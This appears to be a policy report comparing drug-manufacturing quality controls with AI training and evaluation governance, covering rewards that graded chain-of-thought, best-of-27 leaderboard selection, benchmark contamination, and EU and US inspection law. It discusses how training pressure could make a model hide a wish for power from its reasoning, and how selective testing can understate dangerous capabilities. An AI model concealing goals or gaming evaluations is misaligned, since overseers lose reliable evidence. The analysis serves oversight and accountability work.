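For an error that affects 0.01% of examples, the inspector's chance of finding it falls to about 1%, and raising that to 95% would take about 30,000 examples. Software can do better by rewriting the reasoning in an episode, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the reward changes.

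Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that building a fairly reliable check for future training should have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are outsiders' guesses, and Redwood admits it is speculating about what happened inside Anthropic. It adds that inspectors would have to know what to look for. Anthropic exposed the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because the company's priorities were unclear, so the ban on exposing reasoning needs to be a written requirement.

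The smaller error was a deviation that should have led to a search for similar faults. Redwood says Anthropic should have reworked its development process at that point. Anthropic's wider response, the freeze on its training environments, came in April 2026.

OpenAI made the same kind of mistake, and its response looks more like a drug maker's investigation. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes how OpenAI built a system to detect the problem, scanned its earlier training runs and found several affected models. OpenAI then tried to determine the effect on its released products. Access to the reasoning made no measurable difference to the graders' scores, and a measure of how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect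 on that measure, but it didn't rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI showed Redwood a draft and corrected it in response to criticism. The reviewer concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models. The remaining concern is hard to rule out, because a rare habit could disappear without changing an average. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the episodes that the faulty grader scored. The grader scored 1.5% of all episodes, so that would be 15 episodes in a million. (The review says 150, an arithmetic error.) The model could have learned to stop mentioning the wish without changing OpenAI's measure.

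A drug maker that can't show a batch is sound can reject it and make another. An AI developer could retrain the model from the last checkpoint before the error, but after a long run this may cost too much. If the developer keeps the model in use, it should list every safety claim that relied on the model's reasoning being honest and withdraw those it can no longer support. Redwood says that Anthropic's risk report relied little on such claims. The investigation should also cover later models trained on the affected model's output, since they may have learned the same behavior.

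| Case | What would have passed it | What would most likely have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Tests of each change and of the combined model; a trial with users | An impact assessment that asked what else a thumbs-up rewards |
| Grok, May 2025 | Any review or test that the editor could skip | Servers that refuse unsigned prompts |
| Grok, July 2025 | Every check for authorisation | Tests on political questions, with an approver who can refuse |
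| Anthropic's reward code | Approval of each task; tests of the model's answers | A test of whether the reasoning affects the reward |
| The deviation classifier | A person's approval of each rating | A formal change for each new site |

### How much evidence each change needs

A developer can't run weeks of tests for every edit, so the evidence required for a change should depend on how large its effects could be and how easily the developer can undo them. A new system prompt can affect every conversation within minutes, but the developer can restore the old one just as quickly. A bad reward signal acts more slowly, but its effects remain in the model's parameters after someone fixes the code. Prompt changes therefore need tight access controls and close monitoring after release, while reward changes need most of their evidence before they are used in training.

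The tiers below follow this principle. The delays are rough estimates. "Serving code" means the software that runs the model for customers, including its compression and safety filters.

| Change | Evidence needed first | Approver | How to undo it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (the model's parameters) | Full safety and behaviour tests of the exact version for release, compared with the last version and an older baseline | Someone outside the training team who can block the release | Restore the old version | Weeks |
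| Reward | A list of what else it could reward; proof that the grader sees only permitted text; a small trial run | A named engineer from another team, and a safety reviewer | Retrain | Days to weeks |
| Data mix | Source records, filter tests and a small trial run | A named engineer from another team | Retrain | Days |
| System prompt | Automated tests on ordinary and sensitive questions | A second person, from outside the product team if the topic is political or concerns safety | Restore the old prompt | Hours |
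| Serving code | The same questions put to the old and new versions; a check that the filters still work | A second engineer | Restore the old code | Hours |

A new use for an unchanged model also needs an assessment, and belongs in the top tier if the model gains the power to act on its own.

If engineers want to change the rewards 20 times during a training run and each review takes three days, reviewing them one at a time would add 60 days. Combining the changes into two groups would cut this to six days, but then nobody would know which change caused a problem, as with GPT-4o. A better way to save time is to copy the FDA's advance approvals. For example, reviewers could approve a type of programming task and its grader once, and engineers could then add more tasks of that type whenever the automated tests pass.

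Emergencies need a faster process. OpenAI could hardly have waited a day for approval to edit its prompt that Sunday night. Anyone on duty should be able to restore the last approved version immediately. Other urgent changes could go ahead if a second person agrees, with a full review the next day. If the log shows an emergency every week, staff are probably using this process to avoid the normal one.

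Even with these shortcuts, a careful developer might release each model weeks later than a rival that skipped the reviews. That delay would give the careful developer's engineers a strong incentive to describe a new reward as a minor adjustment, so the person who requests a change shouldn't choose its tier.

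## Do the rules against selective testing apply to AI evaluations?

Reviewers who approve a change to a model rely mostly on test results, so a developer in a hurry could get approval by repeating a test until the model passes. That would be testing into compliance, like the retesting at Able Laboratories.

Suppose a batch of tablets is too weak, but the test is imprecise enough to pass it 20% of the time. If the laboratory tests the batch five times and files only a pass, the chance of releasing it rises from 20% to

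1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

The FDA's 2018 guidance therefore calls for laboratories to keep all their data, even results that they have a sound scientific reason to discount.

The same applies when someone reanalyzes existing data instead of running a new test. A chromatograph's software lets an analyst redraw the baseline under a peak, which makes the peak look larger or smaller. The FDA wants firms to follow written procedures for this and keep every version of the result. AI developers can similarly change a result by rescoring a model's saved answers with a more lenient grader.

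### Investigating a failed test

The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) describes what a firm should do when a test result falls outside the specified limits, for example when tablets that must contain 90% to 110% of the labelled dose test at 89%.

The investigation starts in the laboratory. The analyst keeps the prepared solution and tells a supervisor, who checks the method, calculations and instrument without assuming a cause. They may inject the same solution again to see whether the instrument briefly malfunctioned. If they find clear evidence of a laboratory error, a retest can replace the original result. An analyst who spills some of the sample should record the spill immediately and stop the test rather than finish it to see the result.

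If the laboratory finds no error, the quality unit leads a wider investigation that includes production. It may order retests of the original sample, often by a second analyst. The firm should set the maximum number of retests in advance and not change it in response to the results. Even if the firm rejects the batch, it has to look for the cause, because other batches may have the same fault.

The firm can't cancel out the failing result by averaging it with passing retests. If two retests give 90% and 91%, the average of all three results is 90%, which is within the limits, but the FDA points out that the retests tend to confirm the original failure. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% also average 90%, but they vary too much to be reliable.

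In another of the FDA's examples, a batch fails its first test with a result of 89.5%, then seven retests give results between 98.8% and 99.1%. Investigators find no laboratory error and nothing unusual in production. The quality unit might release the batch, but it has to give the unexplained failure full consideration. An AI developer that followed this rule couldn't dismiss a bad safety result as a fluke just because the next few runs went well.

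### Locking the test away

PIC/S's draft Annex 22 has similar rules for testing AI models, which would suit language models too even though the draft excludes them.

Before the test, an expert in the manufacturing process sets the pass marks, which must at least match the performance of the process the model will replace. The firm also approves a test plan that covers the data, each step and the calculations. The firm must investigate and justify any departure from the plan, missed pass mark or failure to use all the test data.

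If the firm takes its test data from the same pool as its training data, the model's developers must never have had access to the test data. The firm must store the test data in only one place and log every access to it. No one who has seen it may help train the model. If the firm is too small to separate staff this way, someone who has seen the test data may work on training only alongside a colleague who hasn't.

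The firm must also record which data it used for testing, when, and how many times. The count matters because a developer can tune a model to a test without training on the questions. If engineers try 50 settings and keep the one that scores best, they have used the test to choose the settings, and the model's score on that test is no longer independent evidence.

### Meta's 27 variants

Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and developers advertise high rankings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. The total was 43 including those on the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Developers could publish only the score of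 the variant they chose.

The researchers entered the same model twice under different names to show how much luck this allows. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena, the organisation behind the site, replied that the scores of the identical entries were within each other's margins of error. This is true, but a developer that can publish the higher-scoring of two identical entries benefits from that error. Arena also said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as capacity allowed. It argued that helping developers find their best model is good. Willison, a technology blogger, objected that Arena's initial response ignored the main problem, the unpublished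 scores of the losing variants.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. The paper's simulation is a poor guide because its figures are inconsistent, with one passage giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and another about 50 points from 20. Arena said the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site, and Arena was defending its reputation.

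### How much the best of 27 gains

The gain is fairly easy to estimate. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, and their measured scores differ only through random noise. Let Φ(*x*) be the chance that one variant's score is less than *x* standard deviations above its true level. The chance that all 27 are below that point is Φ(*x*)^27. The best score has an even chance of exceeding the point where

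Φ(*x*)^27 = 0.5, so Φ(*x*) = 0.5^(1/27) ≈ 0.975 and *x* ≈ 1.95

The average best score is slightly higher, about 2.0 standard deviations above the true level. If the variants differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real and its score is less inflated.

The identical entries in the experiment had margins of error of about 20 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, one standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 20 points by chance. Arena's lower estimate is plausible for models with more votes, since more votes reduce the noise.

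The same calculation works for a fixed set of questions. If a model's true success rate is 80%, the noise in its score on 500 questions is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

so the best of 27 would appear about 3.6 points too good. This is probably too high, because variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions. If their scores have a correlation of ρ, the gain shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ).

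Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in a family of small fine-tuned models. It was 0.46 when they treated the choice of individual questions as random, and 0.92 when they treated the choice of whole subjects as random. These figures would cut the gain to about 2.6 and 1.0 points respectively. They also examined 394 leads between neighbouring models on another public leaderboard and found that 391 were too small to distinguish from chance, even without any hidden variants.

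In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) found that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. They estimate that luck inflated the leaders' score by 0.9 points in their snapshot of the leaderboard, and they could not reliably tell the top 13 of 173 models apart.

By the same calculation, reporting the lowest of 27 scores on a test of dangerous abilities could understate a model's score by 3.6 points, making the model look less dangerous than it is.

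Developers can avoid the problem by choosing the winner with one set of questions and measuring it with another. The winner may have been lucky on the first set, but there is no reason to expect the same luck on the second. Similarly, Arena promised that if a developer tests more than 10 variants in parallel, Arena will mark the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes.

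### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Choosing which questions to count can distort a score as much as choosing between models. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from real problems in 12 open-source software projects. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check it. OpenAI introduced the benchmark in 2024 after experts screened an older version for faulty tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

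OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). One hidden test required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so it rejected correct fixes that used another name.

Other faults made scores too high. OpenAI used a model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or specific wording from the description, so this material was evidently in their training data. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning recalled release notes that mentioned a detail missing from the task.

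Dropping the 82 faulty tasks could raise a model's score even though the model hadn't changed. If a model solved 400 of the 500 tasks and none of those 82, its score would rise from 80% to 400 ÷ 418, or about 96%. Each exclusion would have a sound reason, but OpenAI looked for faulty tests only among tasks that a model had trouble solving, so the tasks that models passed because they remembered the answers would still count. An investigation that starts only from failures will tend to raise the score, so developers should examine suspicious successes as well.

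OpenAI avoided this bias by abandoning the benchmark and recommending a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. Its evidence also covered rivals' models, which makes the decision easier to trust. Another developer might drop a benchmark because its models had fallen behind rivals', so any developer that retires a test should publish its last score and the reason. Evaluators should also disclose smaller exclusions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, for example, states that Epoch's evaluations use only 484 of the 500 tasks.

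Nobody can make public test questions secret again, but filtering them out of training data helps. Outside bodies can keep new questions secret. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST described a programme that tests volunteers' models on unseen data in a closed environment (NIST, 2026).

### Separating exploratory tests from reported ones

Developers could adopt several of the drug rules almost unchanged. They could log every run, set pass marks in advance and count each use of a test set. Answers and scores take up far less space than checkpoints, so storage is a weak excuse for deleting them.

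The limit on retests needs more adaptation. A drug maker tests a finished batch against an approved specification, while an AI developer is still working out what to build and may need thousands of tests. Evaluators looking for dangerous abilities should try many prompts, because a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of governments that includes the US and the UK. Its *Best Practice* (2026) suggests dividing a test's questions into three separate sets. Evaluators use a handful to explore, about 70% to 80% to adjust their prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. They also record every setting they tried and discarded. The advice covers automated tests of ability, not tests of safeguards or of how a model is inclined to behave, but the same split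 would often work for those too.

Engineers can run the unreserved questions as often as they like, but any run on the reserved questions should count as a test and be reported, whatever they call it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends labelling each run as debugging, development or final. If engineers could choose the label after seeing the score, they could call a failure "debugging". Drug analysts did much the same when they labelled real samples as equipment checks. Software should assign the label based on which questions the run used.

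Reserving questions for the final score makes that score less precise, because it is based on fewer questions. If a developer reserves 100 of 500 questions, the standard error for a model with an 80% success rate rises from 1.8 percentage points to 4. Developers need larger tests or have to accept wider margins of error.

Models can also answer the same question differently each time, so one attempt per question may not be enough. The FDA allows a laboratory to average repeated measurements if the approved method specifies how many to take. A developer could likewise decide in advance to run each question five times and report the average, but it shouldn't add a sixth run just because the first five were disappointing.

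A drug maker has to reject a batch that fails, but an AI developer can train a failed model further and test it again. This is legitimate because the result is a new model, but reusing the same reserved questions would amount to training until the model passes that particular test. The developer should test the new model on new questions and disclose the earlier failure.

For safety tests, the developer should also decide in advance what it will do if the model fails. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the types of harm, the sampling method and the decision criteria before any decision to deploy. Otherwise, a developer whose model misses the pass mark can conclude afterwards that the mark was too strict.

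### The minimum record behind a score

*Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a shared format for evaluation results and the context needed to interpret them. The format makes scores easier to compare, but it doesn't capture results that nobody submits, so the record behind a published score has to cover the discarded attempts as well as the chosen one.

| What to record | What it would expose |
|---|---|
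| A hash of the exact model, plus its system prompt and filters | A score from a different version |
| The dated test plan, with pass marks and the number of runs | A pass mark that someone chose after seeing the result |
| A hash of the question set, and the reason for each exclusion | Questions dropped because the model failed them |
| Every use of the reserved questions, by any model | Repeated tries at the same test |
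| The number of candidate models, and how the developer chose between them | The best of 27 presented as a single try |
| Prompts, tools, computing limits and attempts per question | A model that had more help than its rivals |
| All raw answers and scores, including failed and aborted runs | Missing failures and lenient rescoring |
| Departures from the plan, and the investigation of each | A bad result dismissed without a cause |
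| Checks for leaked questions | A score that reflects memory |
| Who ran the test and who approved the result | A developer's team approving its own work |

The developer can keep the questions and raw answers private and publish a short summary with the score. For example, it might report that the model got 82% on 500 reserved questions in a single run, with a margin of error of 3.4 points, and that engineers picked the model from 27 candidates using other questions. If the developer instead reported that they picked it using the same 500 questions, readers would know to subtract a few points from the score.

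## Which laws require AI training records, and who may inspect them?

An AI developer can keep a full record of its tests and refuse to show it to anyone. Drug makers can't refuse, because US federal law lets inspectors into their plants and punishes firms that keep them out. The European Union now has some similar powers over AI developers, but the documents it requires are much less detailed than a drug maker's batch records.

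### Why drug makers open their files

Section 704 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, lets FDA inspectors enter a drug plant at reasonable times after showing their credentials and a written notice. The FDA can examine records on site, and it can also demand them before or instead of a visit, at the firm's expense. It has to describe the records it wants and explain why.

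Part 11 also requires firms to make their computer hardware, software and documentation readily available for inspection. An inspector who doubts a printout can therefore examine the system that produced it.

Drug companies can't keep a record from inspectors by making it informal. If someone authorises the release of a batch by email, the FDA treats the email as a manufacturing record that its inspectors may read. Inspectors also routinely ask for records kept for other purposes, such as shipping records, if they could help reconstruct what happened. For an AI training run, the equivalents would include chat messages about a restart and the computing cluster's job records.

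It is illegal to refuse an inspection, and since 2012 the U.S. Code has also treated a drug as adulterated if the plant's owner delays, denies or limits one. Under Section 501(a)(2)(B), which Congress added in 1962, a drug is also adulterated if it wasn't made according to good manufacturing practice, even if the drug itself has no defect. A firm with bad records therefore gains little by keeping inspectors out, because it can lose the right to sell the drug either way.

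Open refusals to allow inspections seem to be rare. Fleder, then head of the Justice Department's consumer litigation office, reported that the FDA sought court warrants for only 12 of its more than 20,000 inspections in fiscal year 1988. The figure is old, and a firm that lets inspectors in may still hide things from them, as Ranbaxy did.

Section 704 doesn't give inspectors access to financial and pricing data, most sales and personnel data, or research data other than certain data on regulated products. An AI law shouldn't copy these exclusions. Training a frontier model is largely research, so a developer could claim that the research exclusion covered most of its logs. Its computing bills, which can reveal training runs missing from the logs, might count as financial data.

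### What Europe asks developers to write down

The closest equivalent for AI is the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. *Article 53* requires developers of these models to keep up-to-date technical documentation of each model's training, testing and evaluation results, and to give it to the authorities on request. They must also give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for this summary.

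Some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless they pose a "systemic risk". This category covers the most capable models, whose failures could affect the whole EU market, so it should include frontier models.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. Developers have to describe where the training data came from, how they selected and filtered it, and how many data points it contains. They must give the amount of computing used, the training time, and the main design choices with the reasons for them. For models with systemic risk, they add a detailed description of their evaluations and results and, where applicable, of adversarial testing and fine-tuning.

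Most of this corresponds to a drug maker's approved formula and instructions rather than its batch record. The annex requires a general account of how the developer trained the model. It doesn't expressly require the restart at step 41,340, the name of the engineer who skipped 100 blocks of data, the hashes of the files the run loaded, or the 26 variants the developer tested and discarded. A developer could describe its filters accurately without recording that one was off for a week.

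*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request documentation and any additional information it needs to assess a developer's compliance. This could include run logs and lineage records, if they exist, but the Act has no predicate rule requiring developers to keep training logs.

### What the Commission can inspect

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can evaluate the model itself when the documents aren't enough or when it is investigating systemic risks. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission appoint independent experts for this work and request access to the model, including its source code.

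*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on July 20, 2026, lets the European Commission request access to a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It also lets the Commission require the developer to stop logging what evaluators do, so that the developer can't learn which tests they ran. This makes sense for a secret test, but the regulation also allows for evaluators who modify the state of the system while they use it. Evaluators should therefore keep their own audit trail, because otherwise nobody could later tell whether an odd result came from the model or from something they changed.

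The Commission has been able to enforce these powers with penalties since August 2, 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules for general-purpose AI models, supplying misleading information, or withholding access. In urgent cases, the Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

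None of these articles lets officials enter a developer's offices as an FDA inspector can, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, comes closer. It lets AI Office officials enter business premises, copy data, question staff and seal records. They can also order a company to retain any data and documents needed to assess its compliance. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares these powers to those of competition regulators, and notes that a company that keeps resisting can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

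The new powers don't cover general-purpose models themselves, only AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model, with exceptions for some uses. This limit may not matter much in practice, because most frontier developers sell a chatbot built on their own model. Officials may use what they collect only for "the purpose of this Regulation", which seems broad enough to include the rules for models. But an official who enters to investigate a chatbot would have to explain why the pretraining logs were relevant.

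A bigger obstacle is that the officials can enter only premises in the EU, and a frontier developer may train its models in Texas and have only a sales office in Dublin. They might be able to copy whatever the Dublin staff can open, but they couldn't question the engineers who ran the training or look at the machines. The FDA has the same problem with factories in India. A foreign plant can turn inspectors away, but under section 501 its drugs then count as adulterated, and the FDA can stop them at the border. The AI Act could similarly make access to training sites abroad a condition of selling the model in Europe.

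### American laws rely on published summaries

The United States has no federal counterpart to section 704 for AI training, and existing duties come from state law. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and could be fined at least $1 million a day.

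California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a report with each new model and a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, in most cases within 15 days. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners of the data, whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected the data. New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

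| Law | What a developer must produce | Who sees it | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Technical documentation and a public summary of training content | The AI Office and national authorities; the public sees only the summary | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and incident reports | The public; a state office receives the incident reports | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
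| California AB 2013 | A summary of the training datasets | The public | None in the law itself | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | A safety framework and incident reports | The public and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |

None of these laws expressly requires a log of the training run. AB 2013 comes closest on data lineage, but the summary it requires describes whole datasets. A developer that used an outdated copy of a dataset, as Marin did, could write the same summary as if it had used the right one.

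SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company can be fined for making them in its published reports. But California has no inspectors who routinely compare the reports with the logs, so the attorney general would probably need a tip or an incident to know where to look. The fines are also small for the largest companies. In under 11 minutes, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in enough to pay the maximum fine for one violation.

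New York nearly enacted something closer to a predicate rule. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their safety tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to keep these records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to make it more like California's law.

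The passed bill also had the most sensible retention period. A drug maker can count from a batch's expiry date, but an AI model has none, and a developer may use its output to train new models for years. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years anything they redact from their published documents. In Europe, developers can show that they comply with Article 53 by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories agree to keep their documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market. Developers based outside the EU need a representative there who keeps a copy for the same period. Ten years is long for this industry, but a period that starts at release could still end before all the models built on the original are withdrawn. Starting the period at withdrawal would avoid this.

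### When a record has to be deleted

A drug manufacturer's batch records contain little that belongs to anyone else, but training data consists largely of other people's writing and includes some of their personal details. These people may have a right to have it deleted. EU data protection law lets individuals demand the erasure of their personal data in some circumstances. Copyright holders can opt out of having their work mined for training, and a developer's copyright policy under Article 53 must respect this. Authors whose books came from pirate sites will usually want the copies destroyed.

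But the author's lawyer may need the copy as evidence that the developer took the book, and a regulator may need it to check the public summary of training content. Once the text is gone, no verifier can rerun the training steps that used it. If a dataset is deleted soon after someone complains about it, an outsider can't easily tell whether the developer was obeying the law or destroying evidence.

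When a developer deletes training data, it would help to log which data it removed, who requested the deletion, who approved it, and which models had already trained on the data. Before the deletion, someone outside the training team should check whether a court or regulator has ordered the company to keep the data.

If the material is in dispute, the developer could remove it from all training systems and give a sealed copy to an outside custodian until the case ends. Someone could still steal that copy, and copyright holders or people whose medical details it contains may object to its being kept. The copy should be kept only until a fixed date, and only a court or regulator should be able to open it.

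In other cases the developer can delete the text and keep its hash, source and dates. This works quite well for a book, because anyone with the same file can hash it and look for a match. It works badly for short personal details such as phone numbers. There are only 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers, and a good graphics card can hash them all within seconds, so anyone with the hash of a phone number can recover the number. Developers should hash whole documents rather than short details, but someone may still be able to recover a name from the hash of a guessable document, such as a form letter with one name in it.

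### Choosing an inspector

A public agency has the legal power to demand records and no commercial reason to be lenient with a developer. So few companies train frontier models that a small agency could visit each one every year, which makes the usual complaint about public inspectors, that they have too many sites to visit, as the FDA does in India, less of a concern. The agency is more likely to have trouble hiring people who understand a training run, since developers pay them far more.

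Licensed private auditors could supply some of this expertise. For medical devices, the U.S. Code already requires the FDA to accredit outside inspectors, and an eligible manufacturer may pick one from the FDA's list. The inspectors can't be owned by a manufacturer, supplier or vendor of regulated products, or have any financial tie to one, including consulting work. They must keep what they learn confidential from everyone but the government and publish a yearly statement on how well they have followed the conflict-of-interest rules. The FDA periodically audits the inspectors.

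When manufacturers choose their inspectors, a lenient inspector will attract more customers. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, raised the same problem for AI. It would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Its early text gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, so developers would have had a strong reason to choose the most lenient certifier.

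The EU avoids this by having the European Commission choose the experts who evaluate general-purpose models. Its rules on their independence are looser than the American ones for device inspectors. The Commission must consider any contract an expert has had with the developer or a rival in at least the previous 12 months, but the contract doesn't automatically disqualify them. A strict ban might leave very few candidates, because many people with the right skills have worked for a frontier developer or been paid to test its models. The looser rule is probably right for now, as long as the experts' declarations of interest are public.

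Experts can be independent of a developer that pays them. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendment, some high-risk AI systems need an outside assessment before sale. The company pays the assessor directly, but the assessor acts for the Commission, which can end the assignment immediately if the work is poor. Audits of frontier AI could use the same arrangement.

Developers also object that audits could expose their secrets. An auditor who works for two rivals could carry ideas between them without copying a file. Theft of the model's weights is a more serious danger, because the thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Each person given employee-level access is another target for hackers and foreign intelligence services. The Commission has to assess its experts' security before it appoints them, but a small research group is unlikely to match the defences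 of a frontier developer.

Auditors can reduce the risk by working inside the developer's own secure systems and taking away only their notes and hashes of the records they read, so they can tell if the developer later alters those records. They can answer most questions about a training run without the weights. For example, they can find out who approved a restart, or how many times the developer ran a safety test, from logs that would be of little use to a thief.

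An internal quality unit avoids these secrecy problems and can review a training run while there is still time to correct it. It also knows which records should exist, while an outsider has to work that out. But at Able Laboratories the quality department forged the results, so someone outside the company needs to check the unit's work. In the most workable arrangement, the quality unit would review every important entry, auditors chosen by an agency would check a sample, and the agency would keep the power to enter the premises and read all the records. If the agency relied on the auditors' reports alone, it could not tell if the auditors were too lenient.

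### What happens to an employee's warning

Under FDA guidance, a drug maker that receives a report that a required record may be false must investigate it fully within its quality system rather than informally, whoever made the report. The firm must determine the effect on patients, the product and the reliability of the data, and find and fix the root cause. Employees can also email the FDA directly. The agency suggests that firms with past problems set up an anonymous reporting system and remove the people responsible for those problems from jobs where they can influence the data.

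California's SB 53 bars frontier AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports each quarter to their directors and officers, except any director or officer the report accuses. A channel like this would have suited AveXis because the accused executives there could see the quality system.

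However, the protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not cover an engineer on the data team who notices that someone has backdated a filter's approval, or a contractor who grades answers. Backdating the approval also may not create a catastrophic risk or violate SB 53, because the law doesn't require the approval record. A drug company's employee has an easier case to make, because falsifying a required record is a violation even if the drug is fine.

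The EU's protection is wider in this respect. The AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of any infringement of the Act, and the directive covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees. But an employee who reports a false record still has to connect it to a duty in the Act. That would be straightforward if a developer falsified its technical documentation, but if an engineer falsified a log that the Act never required, the employee would have to argue that the false log had made the documentation wrong too.

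## Where do the pharmaceutical rules fail to fit AI?

Medicines regulators have had trouble fitting AI into their rules, even for the limited jobs it does inside drug factories. PIC/S's draft Annex 22 covers models with a direct effect on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must be static, meaning they don't keep learning while in use, and deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output.

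A released language model usually meets the first condition, because its developer has frozen the parameters. It fails the second because the software normally picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns. Under the draft, such models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". A firm may use them for less critical work if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

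### Regulators reconsider the ban

*European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that many commenters on the draft opposed banning a whole technology. They wanted the rules to depend on how critical the task is and what controls surround the model. At a meeting in February, industry associations told the EMA that they wanted the option of using language models even in critical tasks (EMA, 2026). Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the agency's working group of inspectors, said in May that the drafters had to decide whether to classify models by their impact and risk instead of by whether their output varies (O'Connell, 2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*).

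EMA held a workshop on the problem on June 30. *Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development* lists the questions EMA sent to experts. EMA asked what "the validation paradigm for adaptive models" would be, meaning how anyone could validate a model that keeps changing. It also asked whether guardrails, which are checks that block or flag a model's bad output, still work after someone updates the model. Another question was whether some decisions are so critical that no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

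In EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), the speakers on all six topics represent trade or professional associations in the drug industry. They know the factories well, but many of the associations' members want to use AI, so EMA would be wise to seek other evidence on where to forbid it.

*How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* (O'Connell, 2026) still described the annex as a work in progress on November 25. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of the year for giving the European Commission a final text, so publication may come later. The drug industry therefore doesn't yet have a finished method for validating language models that an AI regulator could borrow.

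### A product without a single purpose

The draft requires an expert in the manufacturing process to approve a detailed description of a model's intended use before the model is tested. The description must include every common and rare variation in the data the model will receive. The firm then divides these inputs into subgroups where appropriate, for example by factory or type of defect, and collects enough test data for each. For a camera that inspects vials, the expert could list the colours of glass, the fill levels and the kinds of crack.

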